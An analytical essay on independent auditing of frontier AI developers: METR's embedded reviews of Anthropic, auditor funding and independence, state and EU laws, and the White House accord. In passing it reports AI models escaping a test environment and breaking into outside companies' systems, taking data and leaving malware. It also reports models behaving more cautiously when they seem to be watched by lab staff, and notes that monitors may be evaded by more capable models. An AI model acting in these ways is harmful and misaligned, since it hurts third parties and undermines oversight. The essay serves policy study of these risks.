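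*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

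The distinction could matter in practice. A doubled pace of progress is part of Anthropic's definition of a highly capable model, and so part of what makes an outside review compulsory. If METR meant that threshold, a company estimate only slightly below it helped keep the review voluntary.

A team from METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic estimating how fast the company was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure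 were 1.3 or 3 times.

The range was too wide for an auditor to honestly certify that the pace had or had not doubled. METR could still correct the impression of certainty in the public report, which is useful even without a verdict.

Readers cannot check much of this for themselves. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help competitors move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say which depended on the removed evidence.

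The terms of METR's last three rounds of work differed considerably.

| Published | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over publication | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, on automated research | A private supplement and written answers to questions | Could redact or veto | Nothing |
| October 2026, on misalignment | The internal risk report only | Could redact or veto | Nothing |
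| November 2026, on automated research | Internal data, interviews and the private risk report | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the October review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic did not use its veto in May or October, and in May it had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had not been published. But a veto can influence reviewers even if the company never uses it, and it gives the company more control than its policy allows in a compulsory review.

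Deeper access let METR reach better-informed conclusions, but the public could see less of the evidence behind them. Some of this is unavoidable, because the evidence METR most needs is often what competitors would most like to have. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement more as its access improves.

### Judging without an agreed standard

An auditor without an agreed standard can ask experts for their opinions, compare the company with its competitors, or test the company's own argument for gaps. METR has done all three at Anthropic, and each method has a different difficulty.

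Experts can weigh evidence that no rule anticipated, but they disagree. Brinsa reports that most but not all of the METR staff who worked on the November assessment thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast. These staff had the same access and worked for the same organisation, so two rival firms with different access would probably disagree more.

Comparing a developer with others gives an auditor an outside reference, though not always a clear one. Using Anthropic's own index of test scores, METR estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9. When it included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the gap, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less finely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. An auditor who picked either number without explaining the other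 would mislead readers. Comparing developers also can't show whether the whole industry is careful enough.

Testing the developer's argument relies least on an outside standard, because the developer supplies the conclusion that the argument has to support. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) suits this approach well. Anthropic breaks its case into eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. A reviewer can challenge each claim separately and show what happens to the conclusion if that claim fails.

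In its May review, METR graded the main claims on whether Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly and whether the reasoning was sound, and stated separately whether it agreed with them. It could therefore report that a claim was probably true but badly supported, which a pass or fail grade would have hidden. This method can show that an argument for "very low" risk does not work, but not how low the risk ought to be. A developer that claimed only that its risks were "moderate" would have an easier claim to defend.

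In its own policy, Anthropic recommends that developers make strong arguments for safety instead of following a fixed list of controls, and acknowledges that parties may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. A company could therefore fail under one auditor and pass under another without changing anything. That would be unfair, and it would give other companies a reason to look for the more lenient auditor.

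An unreliable verdict can still be worth having. In the hypothetical calculation used earlier for compliance reviews, a reader thought a framework had a 0.40 chance of being adequate, and a pass left the reader 37% confident that it was both adequate and followed. Now add an adequacy reviewer who passes 80% of adequate frameworks and, by mistake, 30% of inadequate ones. Out of 1,000 frameworks, 400 are adequate and 320 of those pass, while 180 of the 600 inadequate ones also pass:

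P(adequate, given a pass) = 320 / 500 = 0.64

Multiplying by the 0.92 chance that the company follows its framework gives 0.59.

| What the reader learns | Framework adequate | Adequate and followed |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance pass only | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Compliance pass, and an adequacy pass from the reviewer above | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Compliance pass, and an adequacy pass from a much weaker reviewer, who passes 60% of adequate and 40% of inadequate frameworks | 0.50 | 0.46 |
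| Compliance pass, and the most favourable of four adequacy verdicts, each as reliable as in the second row | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Even the much weaker reviewer adds more than a perfect compliance auditor could, because the reader's main doubt is whether the framework is adequate. But most of the benefit disappears if the company can approach four reviewers and publish only the best result. An inadequate framework then has a 76% chance of passing at least once, assuming the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If they share evidence and methods, approaching more of them would help the company less.

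Inconsistent verdicts therefore do the most damage when the company chooses its auditors and decides which verdicts are published. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping for auditors, and would let companies correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. Two teams could also judge the same evidence separately before seeing each other's work. Any disagreement would show readers how uncertain the verdict was, though a second review as deep as METR's would take several more months of expert time.

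### Who chooses and who pays

Auditors who judge whether a framework is good enough have more room to be lenient than auditors who check a list, so financial ties to the company are more dangerous. An auditor can defend a generous judgment more easily than a false claim that the company ran a test.

METR's position is unusually strong in this respect because it took no payment from Anthropic for its work inside the company. It did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. This required some trust in the models of the company it was auditing, but that is a much smaller dependence than a fee. METR can afford to refuse fees because it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Few other organisations could do the same, and donors have their own views about AI, which could also affect an auditor's independence.

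In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes testing Anthropic's models and their safeguards.

Money on that scale could pay to train far more evaluators than donations have so far. Accenture is also large enough to survive without Anthropic. But it earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so a finding that frontier systems were unsafe could hurt its main business. It will presumably also want a return on its investment, and the developers it evaluates are the obvious customers. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation.

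METR and Accenture are both taking on a new role as embedded evaluators, working inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They can observe a model during training, follow decisions as people make them, and talk to staff without going through an official contact. A reviewer who sees only a finished report, as METR did for its October review, relies on the company to know what belongs in it.

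EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies the evaluators with equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says the company cannot veto their conclusions, which is a clear improvement on the terms METR had previously accepted. Anthropic can still require some redactions. It also gave the access voluntarily, and no standards yet specify what embedded evaluators must be able to see, so another developer could use the same term for a much weaker arrangement.

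Giving evaluators access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that holds secrets from several developers would be an attractive target, and one serious leak could lead all of them to share less.

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors disclose all financial relationships with the companies. They also want a waiting period for anyone who moves between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, and call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they judge.

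For example, developers could pay into a common fund and have someone else assign the auditors. A developer would then be unable to replace an auditor it disliked, so auditors would not lose work for giving a harsh verdict. But unless a government required developers to take part, they could refuse to contribute, or could withdraw after a bad result.

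## What laws and government agreements ask auditors to check

Governments can require audits that developers would rather avoid and decide what auditors must check, but so far few have done so. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make large developers publish safety frameworks, but only Illinois requires an outside audit. The European Union relies on outside testing of models and on its own regulator. The six companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 have promised audits, but the promise is not legally binding.

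| Instrument | Who writes the criterion | Must an outsider check it? | May the outsider judge adequacy? | Who sees the result | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer, on subjects the law lists | No | No audit required | The public sees summaries of risk assessments, and a state office receives others in confidence | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
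| New York's RAISE Act | The developer, subject to any rules from the state's financial regulator | No | No audit required | The public sees the framework, and the regulator receives disclosures | Civil penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | Yes, every year | The required audit covers compliance | The law has rules on access to the results and on publication | A breach of state law, if the developer did not implement its framework |
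| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, within limits set by the code | Usually, for tests of models | The European Commission may | The Commission's AI Office, with summaries for the public in some cases | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and limits on sale |
| White House accord | The developer | Yes | Only whether controls work "as intended" | A committee of the company's board | No penalty |

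### California and New York

SB 53's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the text in *California SB 53* (2025) from AGORA, a public archive of AI laws. This duty took effect at the start of 2026.

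The law requires a developer to describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and risks from the company's internal use of its own models. It does not set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are sufficient.

It treats outside assessors in the same way. A developer must describe how it uses them and, when it releases a new model, state how far they were involved. A company that barely used them could comply by reporting that truthfully. A developer must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. Frameworks could therefore come to include future standards, but developers do not have to adopt any particular one.

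California's law does set one part of the criterion itself. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that an AI system commits without meaningful human oversight, or a system escaping its developer's or user's control. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses a far higher threshold for severe harm. An auditor could therefore check whether a company's framework covers the smaller disasters included in California's definition. This would be a modest test of adequacy that does not depend on the company's own view of what counts as severe.

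SB 53 also requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. That would have helped outsiders understand the unexplained revisions by Google DeepMind and xAI, although the law does not require the justification to be sound. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. If they redact a published document, they must describe and justify the redaction as far as confidentiality allows and keep the full text for five years, so a later investigator could compare the two versions.

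The "trust but verify" approach that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe depends on the state checking companies' claims, but much of what the state receives comes from the companies themselves. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose, developers send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, and no independent person has to check them first. Whistleblowers and members of the public can supply other evidence, though few outsiders could tell from a published summary that a company had skipped a test.

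As introduced, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have required large developers to hire auditors to verify compliance and send annual reports to the state's attorney general. Lawmakers dropped that requirement, and California's final law doesn't include one either, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. However, California's own policy working group had recommended third-party audits.

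Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version closely follows California's law. Like that law, it requires large developers to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

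New York's law differs from California's mainly in who will enforce it. New York gives its Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks and insurers, broad power to make and enforce rules. A regulator with that power might demand more precise frameworks than a company would write by itself, and the department's staff know how to supervise firms that run their own risk controls. Large developers will pay mandatory assessments towards its costs. According to MultiState, they will also have to report a safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. BillTrack50, which tracks state bills, lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

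Another New York bill, introduced by Senator Andrew Gounardes in May 2026, would directly address the objection that developers can be audited against weak criteria. Developers would still write their own frameworks, but an office in the Department of Financial Services would have to set minimum standards for them, strict enough "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", according to the official summary (New York State Senate, 2026). The bill was still in committee in June. If it passed, the office would have to decide what level of risk is unreasonable, which the European code leaves to companies.

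### Illinois and the rules for auditors

Illinois went further than California and New York in July 2026, when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. The law requires frontier developers in Illinois to implement and publish a framework, and every year to update it and commission an independent third-party audit. It also has rules on access to the audit results, how long to keep them and what to publish, according to the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised Illinois lawmakers on the bill's wording.

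The audit Illinois requires is a compliance review, so a developer that promises little can pass. But the audit may also be useful in other states. If a company publishes one framework to satisfy several states, an Illinois auditor's finding that the company broke it is also evidence of a possible violation in California and New York. Officials there could act on a published finding without having required the audit themselves.

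California has begun to regulate auditors without making frontier developers hire them. It passed two measures in 2026 on independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies that would assess AI developers or their systems. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for IVOs. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone unregistered from offering or carrying out an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license IVOs and to recommend a bill, which legislators may consider in early 2027.

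A register could exclude auditors who are incompetent or have serious conflicts of interest, but it would not define how much risk is acceptable. The Transparency Coalition says the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, is the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk, and that state lawmakers are using it as a baseline. The framework is voluntary and covers all kinds of AI products, so it is a better guide to how an organisation should manage risk than to which safeguards a model needs if it can find previously unknown software flaws.

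### The European Union

Of the four laws, only the AI Act lets a public authority examine a frontier model directly. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The Code of Practice describes one way to meet those duties. A company that declines to sign it, as Meta did, must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

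The code separates tests of the model from checks on the framework. Signatories must normally have qualified, independent evaluators test a model, as well as testing it themselves. They can skip the independent tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they looked early for suitable evaluators and could not find any. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could make it easier to qualify for by offering evaluators poor terms.

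Signatories must assess at least once a year whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. An adequacy review and a compliance review would cover the same two questions, but the code lets the company answer them itself and send the assessment to the Commission's AI Office. The company also sends the office its framework and a report on each model, and publishes summaries where they are needed to assess or reduce the risk.

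The Act allows the Commission to check the company's answers by requesting documents, evaluating the model, or appointing independent experts to do so on its behalf. Those experts can examine whether the model poses a serious risk, whatever the company's framework says about it. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to require risk reduction measures, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

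These powers come closest to a legally backed adequacy review. The Commission chooses when to use them, so a developer can go for years without an independent examination of its whole safety organisation. Illinois requires an audit every year, but a narrower one. The code also lets each company define its own acceptable level of risk, so a Commission official who thinks that level is too high has to argue the point case by case.

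### What legal force adds: the complaint against OpenAI

In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year. The law requires a company to follow the standard it has written, so failing to follow it can be a violation of the law.

OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the law's requirements, separately from its better-known *Preparedness Framework*. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI said it would assess each new model in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign the model a risk tier from one to three in each category, and each tier would require particular safeguards.

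OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The safety reports for these models gave no tiers and had no sections matching the four categories.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had evaluated the models under the *Preparedness Framework*, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explained how its practices aligned with regulatory requirements. The Midas Project answers that the *Preparedness Framework* includes no assessment of loss of control. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

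OpenAI's defence is most plausible for cyberattacks. It rated Astra Critical, the highest level in the *Preparedness Framework*, which probably gives readers at least as much information as a tier would. The defence is much weaker for loss of control, because the other framework has no equivalent rating. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, which could satisfy its promise to assess the models. But SB 53 separately requires developers to publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments they make under their frameworks, along with the results. An auditor could resolve much of this by checking the tiers and when staff assigned them. California doesn't require an auditor, so the public has a watchdog's reading of the documents and the company's denial.

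The accusation has no legal effect unless the state acts on it. California's attorney general enforces the civil penalties, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains. Private plaintiffs have to rely on other laws. A class action over the Hugging Face attack, for example, accuses OpenAI of violating a California law on computer access and fraud.

When a company's promise has legal force, an official can enforce it and the company can be penalized for breaking it. OpenAI cannot dismiss the Frontier Governance Framework as a statement of intent, because failing to follow it is unlawful. But the penalty is small for a company that was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors that month, since three violations would cost at most $3 million. A lawsuit could still hurt OpenAI more than the fine, because the attorney general could demand internal records and a finding against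 the company would be public.

The law does little to ensure that companies make good commitments. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." OpenAI could drop the tiers from a future version of its framework if it published a justification within 30 days and still described how it sets and assesses thresholds. That would not excuse any earlier violation, but an auditor could no longer fault the company for leaving the tiers out. Companies therefore have a legal reason to publish the thinnest framework the statute allows and keep their more ambitious commitments in a separate, voluntary document. Anthropic's compliance framework is already thinner than its voluntary policy.

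### Proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would create licensed IVOs at the national level. Andrew Freedman and Gillian Hadfield, who support the bill, write in the Fortune article *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) that IVOs would evaluate whether companies' frameworks "actually keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds". Because this would test whether a framework is adequate, a developer could fail the review while following its own framework perfectly.

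Freedman and Hadfield base their case on the incidents of summer 2026. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its records and found that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. A contractor's mistake had given the models internet access during testing. They took data in one break-in and left malware in another. Nobody noticed at the time, and the public learned of the break-ins only because Anthropic chose to disclose them.

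The incidents strongly support checks that do not depend on a company choosing to disclose its failures, but they are weaker evidence that IVOs would have found these particular failures. An assessor reading a framework would probably not have noticed a contractor's mistake in a test environment. To find it, the assessor would have needed system logs and a reason to search them, so the bill's effect would depend heavily on the access it gave IVOs.

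It would also depend on who sets the "acceptable bounds", which Freedman and Hadfield do not address. If Congress or a federal agency set them, the public would gain a standard that developers did not write. If each IVO set its own, developers could look for the most lenient one, although a licensing authority could at least revoke the licence of any IVO that approved everything. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes independent verification. Both writers expect the bill to create a market for independent verification, and they think insurers would eventually rely on IVOs' findings when pricing AI risks. That could give IVOs a reason to be strict, since insurers lose money if an assessor is too generous.

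Some of the difficulty is technical. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that assessors still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they want to know, and that people disagree about which risks matter most and how they might arise. If a law orders an IVO to judge adequacy before a reliable method exists, the first verdicts would rest largely on expert judgement, as METR's reviews of Anthropic do.

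Anthropic drafted a different bill and circulated it in Congress. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. That would be hard to prove when experts may understand the danger poorly until the model is in use.

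The draft would also have overridden some state laws. If it overrode Illinois's audit requirement, it could end the only annual outside audit that any of the three states requires. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A company that helps write the national law on outside evaluation has the same conflict of interest as one that writes its own framework, except that the law would also bind its competitors.

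Neither proposal has become law. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress was at an impasse in late September and President Trump continued to oppose federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had "rendered obsolete" an earlier set of congressional proposals. Without a federal law, the White House turned to a voluntary agreement.

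### The White House accord

Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord on 29 September 2026. xAI is part of SpaceX, which is why later announcements list SpaceX instead. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text, which asks each company to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as their developers want, during training and after release. They cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
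2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the control teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company resolves what they find.

The accord's criterion belongs to the third layer, and the intentions it refers to are the company's. Suppose a developer installs a monitor designed to catch crude hacking attempts by its models. If the monitor catches them, it is operating as intended, and an auditor could pass it even though a more capable model would evade it. The auditor would need a different mandate to say that the developer should have set a more demanding goal.

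The accord includes one result for the auditor to check that does not depend entirely on the company's design. If a model breaks into someone else's systems, something has gone wrong, even if every control worked as designed. After the summer's incidents, this may be the most useful part of the text. The accord provides much less guidance on how the company should judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

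The signatories say the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology. But under the accord, the auditor's reports go to the board committee, and the company does not have to publish them. Customers might therefore learn only that an audit took place, though directors could learn a good deal from it.

The agreement also sets no penalty for breaking the promise, and it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The task force that oversees it has no statutory authority either (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The text leaves open the possibility of turning the commitments into law later. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters the accord was only "a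 start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the result as formalised self-regulation.

Trump defended this approach by telling reporters that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because the models are so complex. Outsiders would have a lot to learn, but they could still do some of the work, since METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports by then.

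The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement that followed. By 31 December 2026, each company must form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it must have "minimum internal standards" for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance with the accord.

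The auditor is therefore due a month before the standards. The early start could be useful, because an auditor needs time to learn a company's systems and can warn that a draft standard is too vague to check. But an auditor that helps write the standard in January will later have to judge its own advice. If the board committee meets by the deadline, it will probably review compliance with standards that are only days old, and with little or no audit evidence, because the companies have set no date for finishing an audit.

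Very little is known about what the standards will require. The White House calls them internal, which suggests that each company will write its own, and its statement does not define a sufficient minimum. The signatories have separately agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards and best practices. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the task force, may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. Under any of these arrangements, the companies would write most of the standards used to audit them.

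The most detailed published criticism of the audit commitment comes from Desai, chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Desai objects that the accord does not define a qualified or independent auditor. Desai also warns that a developer could agree with an evaluator on a narrow scope that omits major risks, then receive a favourable report that customers mistake for a general endorsement. An evaluator that helped design the controls might also be reluctant to criticise them. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent review of the assessors' work.

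Schellman would gain from stricter entry rules, but its warning about scope is harder to attribute to self-interest, since a firm that sells audits could also profit from narrow ones. The warning also follows from the accord's wording, which lets a company decide what its controls are for before anyone checks them.

Desai points to a possible model in a new service from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. The service combines quarterly technical tests of the agents with a SOC 2 examination, a common type of audit for companies that handle other people's data. In a SOC 2 examination, the institute writes the general criteria, the company designs controls to meet them, and the auditor can find that the controls fall short. The accord has the controls and the auditor but no equivalent of the institute's criteria. The new service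 does not supply such criteria for frontier developers, because it is meant for businesses that sell or use AI agents and sets no limit on catastrophic risk.

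## How audit findings could become better standards

The White House accord will send auditors into six companies before anyone outside those companies has written criteria for them. Defenders of this approach expect the audits themselves to lead to better criteria. The process would run roughly as follows:

1. An auditor reaches a commitment in a company's framework and cannot tell whether the company has kept it, or finds that keeping it achieved nothing.
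2. The auditor records why. The wording may be vague, for example, or the evidence may be missing.
3. The auditor, or someone who reads several auditors' reports, compares how other companies handle the same problem.
4. They propose a clearer or stricter requirement.
5. Companies adopt it, either voluntarily or because a customer, standards body or regulator insists.
6. Later audits and incidents test the new requirement, and the process starts again.

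A compliance review can end after the second step. The remaining steps require extra money, permission to share the auditor's findings, and someone willing to change the rule.

### One promise over two audits

In this invented example, three developers each promise to "seek external input" before releasing a major model, and the same firm audits all three.

| Company | First audit | Second audit |
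|---|---|---|
| A | Emailed two professors four days before release, and neither replied | Gave two experts 30 days, then answered each of their nine concerns with the word "noted" |
| B | Gave outside testers three weeks with the model, but nobody recorded what happened to their four concerns | Answered every concern properly, but let the model browse the web after the review had ended |
| C | Delayed the release by two weeks to fix a flaw that outside testers had found | Followed the new requirement, and its experts found another flaw |

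All three companies pass the first audit, because sending an email is a way of seeking input. The auditor cannot fail Company A, but can report that the promise leaves out who counts as external, how long those people get to respond, and what the company must do with their answers.

By comparing the companies, the auditor sees what the promise could mean. Company C's model improved because the testers had enough time and the company acted on what they found. The auditor therefore proposes that companies give the model to at least two experts with no financial interest in the company at least 30 days before release, and answer each of the experts' concerns in writing before anyone approves the release. Companies B and C adopt the proposal voluntarily, and Company A adopts it after a large customer insists.

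The second audit finds that all three companies have complied, but two have exposed gaps in the new requirement. Company A's answers are worthless. Company B's experts never saw the browsing feature, which criminals use for a large fraud a month after release. The auditor proposes that each answer state what the company changed or why it changed nothing, and that adding a major feature reopen the review. Brundage and colleagues call Company B's problem "configuration drift", which can start with a change as small as a looser filter.

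The requirement is now much better than the original promise, but the auditor still does not know whether two experts and 30 days are enough. The auditor could check by comparing the experts' concerns with the problems found after release. If users report twenty serious problems and the experts raised only three of them, the review is missing a lot, even if the company follows the procedure carefully.

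### What auditors can learn from ordinary work

Auditors are well placed to notice vague wording, missing evidence, controls that fail in use and differences between companies. Disagreements between auditors can also show which requirements need rewriting. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60% of 30 cases and were within one point in 97%. They mostly disagreed where documents described a control but gave them nothing concrete to inspect. For example, a document might describe how software is scanned for vulnerabilities without any sign that an automatic check enforced the scanning. Requiring an inspectable record would probably bring the scores closer together. The comparison was small, but auditors could easily repeat it with the commitments in a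 safety framework.

Audits can also improve later audits. Anthropic realised after an early outside audit that sharing more information beforehand would have helped the auditors, according to Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing*.

It is much harder to learn from audits whether a danger threshold is low enough, or whether a safeguard would stop a rare catastrophe that has never happened, because checking compliance does not answer either question.

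### Why years without a catastrophe prove little

Suppose six companies follow the same standard for five years and no catastrophe occurs. Assume that each company's yearly risk stays constant and that the risks are independent. At the usual 95% confidence level, those 30 company-years are still compatible with a risk of about 9.5% per company per year:

(1 − 0.095)<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.05

The six companies would need about 500 years without a catastrophe to show from this record alone that the yearly risk was below one in a thousand.

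The record also does little to distinguish a good standard from a bad one. Suppose a good standard keeps each company's yearly risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and a bad one lets it reach 2%, and an observer thinks the companies are equally likely to be following either. After 30 company-years without a catastrophe, the observer's confidence that the companies are following the good standard should rise only from 50% to 64%. The real increase should probably be smaller, because models are becoming more capable and older models' record is a poor guide to the risks of newer ones.

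In the invented example, by contrast, a single audit was enough to show that Company A's promise was nearly empty. Audit experience may therefore make a standard much clearer long before it shows whether the standard is strict enough. The industry could end up with precise requirements that every auditor interprets the same way but that still allow too much risk.

### Near misses, deliberate tests and incident reports

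A catastrophe may require several safeguards to fail together, but individual safeguards can fail often enough for auditors to count the failures. Suppose a company has three safeguards and each stops 90% of the attacks that reach it. Of 200 attacks, about 20 would get past the first safeguard, two would also get past the second, and on average only 0.2 would get past all three. An auditor could still learn a lot from the attacks that got past one or two safeguards.

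If each of three safeguards stops 90% of the attacks that reach it, one attack in a thousand succeeds. But a trick that defeats one safeguard may also work on the next. If half the attacks that get past the first safeguard also get past the second, and half of those get past the third, one attack in 40 succeeds. Records of attacks that beat two safeguards are especially valuable because they show whether the company's protections share a weakness.

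Near misses are useful only if staff report them. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys at Boeing in which 29% of the employees who certified aircraft on behalf of the US aviation regulator feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) suggests that auditors should expect a responsible company to show them failures its own staff have caught, and should worry if it has none to show.

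Auditors can also test safeguards instead of waiting for an attack. Companies already hire penetration testers to attack their own systems. If a small team breaks through easily, the safeguard is weak, but the company learns less if the team fails, because a government with more time and money might still succeed.

AI models are harder to test in this way because their behaviour can change depending on who seems to be testing them. Krywko reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing the identity of the person asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with people presented as AI lab employees. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning does not. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, wants auditors to sample how models behave when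 the models do not expect to be watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use would not let auditors anticipate new problems.

Auditors need to know whether a test resembles real use before they recommend a new rule based on it, and AI judges do not yet assess this reliably. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), three AI judges scored the same test runs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was between 0.63 and 0.75 on how the tested model behaved, but between −0.04 and 0.15 on how realistic the scenarios were.

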